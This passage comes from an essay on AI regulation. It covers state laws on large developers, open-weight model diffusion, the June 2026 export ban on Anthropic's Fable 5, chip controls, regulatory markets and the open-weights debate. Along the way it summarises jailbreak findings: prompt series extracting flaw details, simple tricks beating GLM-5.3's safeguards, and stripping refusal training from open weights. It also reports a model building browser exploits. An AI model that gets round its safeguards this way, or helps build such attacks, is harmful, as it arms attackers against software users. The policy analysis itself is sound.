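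The prediction about averages is easy to confirm by mistake. Suppose that 1 of 10 large developers and 27 of 90 small suppliers break rules, so the rate for the whole market is 28 per cent. If a new law covers only the large developers, the rate among the remaining firms is 30 per cent, which looks like a decline in standards although no firm has changed its behaviour. A fair test would compare small suppliers before and after the law. Researchers would also need to count victims or successful attacks, because total harm may fall even if the rate of rule-breaking among the firms outside the law rises.

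### Laws that stop at large developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage severe risks and must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

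A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards has no such duties, and neither does almost any paid service in this trade. Indicator's highest estimate for the combined revenue of all nudify services, $36 million a year, is about 7 per cent of the revenue at which a single company would qualify. The threshold spares small firms duties they could hardly meet, but a small firm can still have a powerful model, because it can fine-tune one that somebody else spent a fortune training. European law has a similar problem. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act covers open-weight models.

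Few careless suppliers would need to move to avoid the American rules, since nearly all are already below the $500 million threshold. Customers are more likely to move, because someone whom a regulated developer turns away can download a modified model the same day. The unregulated market could therefore get worse on average even if no firm changes its size or location.

The penalties for large developers are modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. *F* is therefore low in the entry model, and whether a company obeys the law depends mainly on its scruples and on *r*, the lawful business it fears losing. An AI company could share Epsilon's weakness if the people who approve releases or customers are judged only on growth.

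### Weights that nobody can recall

Because spyware needs a regular supply of new exploits, a government that cuts off a vendor's money or supplies can weaken spyware already in use. Open-weight models do not give governments this opportunity, for reasons the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. People with a copy can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests, and can run it where nobody is watching.

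Barred sellers of AI models should return less often than barred spyware sellers, because other people already share copies of the deleted models. Their absence will also do less good, since those copies remain available. Finding few returning uploaders on a host might therefore seem to refute the prediction that loosely regulated markets attract rule-breakers, so researchers should track files as well as people.

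Still, a released model falls behind newer ones, so anyone who wants the latest abilities depends on developers to keep publishing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives an October 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap has widened again. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

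Attackers need a false identity or an illegal reseller only if they want today's best closed model and can't wait about half a year for an open one to match it. Illegal resale should therefore rise and fall with the gap between open and closed models. This refines the prediction about intermediaries, and AI companies could test it with their records of accounts they have closed.

Open models could also make hackers less dependent on exploit brokers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. The exploit components Peter Williams stole had an average price of up to $500,000. They were probably worth far more than the model's attacks because software makers did not yet know about the flaws,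 so the model has not replaced the top of that market, though it may already compete with the lower end.

### Free copies and concentrated computing

In the entry model, a stricter rule reduces total harm unless the remaining sellers take over the departing sellers' customers. A spyware vendor can take on new customers only slowly, since each one needs training and support. Any number of new users can copy an AI model from a public site for free at the same time, so total harm is less likely to fall when governments regulate only the large developers.

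Free release also removes much of the need for paid brokers. A broker cannot earn a mark-up of 10 to 15 per cent on a free file, so the most important intermediaries are the hosts. Many uploaders earn nothing and have no lawful business to lose. With so many users, a supplier cannot vet each one as a spyware vendor can, and a single leaked customer list will not expose the trade.

Computing capacity is concentrated, which works against these tendencies. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has, and even compressed by half they would be too large for most people's computers. Anyone without specialised machines must rent them, and the companies that rent them out can refuse customers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity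 has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

The price of renting computing power will put off hardly anyone, though, so the obstacle would have to be the computing company's checks on its customers. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

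The predictions about returning sellers and permissive hosts should therefore hold best for small models that people can run at home, such as the image generators behind many deepfakes. They should hold less well for the largest models if governments require data centres to check their customers. If sellers of very large modified models are as hard to remove as sellers of small ones, the concentration of computing power matters less than it seems to.

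### The export controls of June 2026

The US government imposed a much blunter restriction in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not tell which customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

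The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (bypass their safeguards). According to Masnick, Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get Anthropic's model to give information about a few security flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the order withheld little that attackers could not get elsewhere. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not detail its concern.

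The controls lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

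Some customers may have gone elsewhere. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on the reseller OpenRouter. The table shows four companies' shares:

| Week in June | Anthropic | Z.ai | MiniMax | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| 9–15, release and ban | 20.7% | 0% | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% | 4.5% |

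*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the ban, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the ban did not affect, lost more share than Anthropic did. OpenRouter's total traffic was also growing, and Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in the week before Fable 5 came out to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. Customers who lost Fable 5 may have used Anthropic's other models.

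Price is another explanation. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chinese companies had the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week before the article. Two months after Fable 5's release, when customers could use it again, it accounted for only about 11 per cent of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026).

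The episode is therefore weak evidence that restrictions send users to more permissive suppliers. It also provides almost no evidence about abusive users, since nearly all this traffic presumably came from people doing ordinary work. It does show that a rule based on nationality is hard to apply to a service that does not record its customers' nationality.

### Chips and rented computing

Advanced chips resemble spyware more than they resemble model weights. They are physical goods from a few makers, and nobody can copy them for free. If the chip market follows the earlier ones, barred buyers will turn to intermediaries in third countries, and this seems to be happening.

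Some of these routes were legal until recently. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore use one in a foreign data centre. Under the rule of November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Removing a model's safeguards takes far fewer chips, so the rule will hardly affect people who modify existing models, though it may slow the training of large new ones.

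*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exporters and data centres must also check who owns their customers. This addresses the problem of subsidiaries, since the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in places such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). In May the bureau had issued guidance reminding exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence too. That requirement dated from 2023, so the guidance did not create a new offence.

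Prosecutions reveal only part of the illegal trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips illegally. Trade data suggest that smugglers sent about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Texas figure is about 5 per cent of the Malaysian estimate, though the two may cover different routes and periods. Trade data offer a partial check on counts of prosecutions because they do not depend on how many smugglers prosecutors catch.

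Well-known companies can be part of these chains. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, that would support the prediction about intermediaries, but it would not show that Nvidia had broken an export rule.

Chip controls also have a limit that controls on spyware supplies may not, because a barred company may be able to use domestic chips instead. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but it went on to release the leading open-weight models for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 used Huawei chips and none from Nvidia. Z.ai's change of name does not support the prediction about barred sellers, because the company made no secret of it. The November rule will provide evidence against the intermediary prediction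 if Chinese companies use foreign data centres less and neither smuggling nor rentals in other countries increase.

### Letting companies choose a regulator

Jurisdiction shopping is usually a problem for governments, but *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes letting AI companies choose their regulator under public control. A government would license several private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. It would set the results they must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and let the regulators choose the methods. Companies could change regulators to save money or trouble, but a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

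The scheme is meant to attract money and engineers to regulation, because public agencies cannot match the industry's spending. Clark and Hadfield give the example of a private regulator that uses AI to search self-driving cars' data for signs of danger. The government would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, as drivers of polluting cars choose a lenient garage. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that regulators might help their clients cheat, and they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a failure of this kind of arrangement. To prevent this, they rely on governments to measure results and on competing regulators to expose one another. They admit that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, since there would be too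 few clients to support several regulators.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government should pay such regulators. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to work safely. Good tests cost the regulator 1 and catch an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a lax regulator spends nothing and catches none. The government can offer a payment of 1.2 in two ways. A "bounty" rewards the regulator only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from one that misses an unsafe company.

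| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is the important one. Under the bounty, good tests frighten companies into behaving, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. It does better by being lax, and the companies then stop being careful. A larger bounty would not help, because a regulator that has deterred every offence has nobody to catch. Under the vigilant payment, the regulator with good tests keeps its 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the lax one loses the payment. In general, good tests pay if

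*g* > *k* / (1 − *q*²),

where *g* is the payment, *k* is the extra cost of good tests and *q* is a lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because companies compete in pairs and the regulator must catch both to keep its money. If a lax regulator catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed the cost of the tests.

The vigilant payment can fail, as the other rows show. If companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators may become complacent and unsafe companies may return. If companies are always unsafe, regulators still lose money on good tests. Bova and colleagues found that the better scheme makes careful regulation common but not universal, and that if regulators catch too many offenders, companies may become cautious when the public would gain from faster progress.

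The hardest condition for a regulatory market in AI to meet is that the government must discover what a private regulator missed. It might manage this for a few large developers. Every company must also hire a regulator before it releases anything, but an anonymous uploader or a foreign host can ignore that requirement. Regulatory markets could therefore help where checks on well-known firms are weak, but they would not do much about sellers who return under new names.

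### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of controls on release or hosting can now cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, whose closed models compete with Z.ai's, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar result for the previous version. It found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

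The best argument for controls is that developers cannot undo a mistaken release, but they can later release a model they kept closed by mistake. Restricting access also gives defenders a head start. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Controls can also be temporary. Z.ai itself thought GLM-5.3 risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

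Defenders of openness answer that many legitimate users also lack access to closed models. Reuters' Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and developers of free software should have advanced defensive tools too. A hospital or a government office can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer can't withdraw the model either, whereas customers who relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in June. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

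They can also argue that the predicted disaster has not arrived. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defended his earlier view that if a model like Mythos had leaked in April, it would have caused more security incidents but no collapse. He had noted little public evidence of much change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. By late October, after a wave of serious software flaws, he still largely held his view but said he was nervous about it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues nearly the opposite from the same premise. Most of the criminal economy does not depend on any one task, so a private AI agent that helps with many of them could change it deeply.

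A few months without a disaster are limited evidence for Lambert's view, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims may not know which model an attacker used. The British warning in November is evidence against that view, though it described cheaper and more frequent attacks, not new kinds of attack.

Even people who fear these models may doubt that restriction can still work. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that governments no longer believe they can keep such abilities from malicious users. The leading open models come from China, so an American ban on releasing weights would mostly affect trailing developers. American hosts could refuse to carry the Chinese models, but other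 sites already copy files from Hugging Face, and a Chinese host is outside American control.

Resilience works against attackers whatever model they use. The Firefox test exploited the delay between a fix being published and reaching users' computers. Shortening that delay would protect people from attackers using open or closed models, and from human hackers, but it would not help someone whose photograph a nudify service has used. Restrictions on hosts and payment companies make more sense against nudify services, even if some sellers return.

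Holding back a model for six months helps against hacking only if defenders spend the time fixing software, and they can fix more if they have the model first. Two weeks, as with GLM-5.3, may be enough to find many flaws but not to get the fixes onto most people's machines. A developer could instead tie the release date to the share of users who have installed the most important fixes. That would give its security partners a measurable target, though a competitor with a similar model might not wait.
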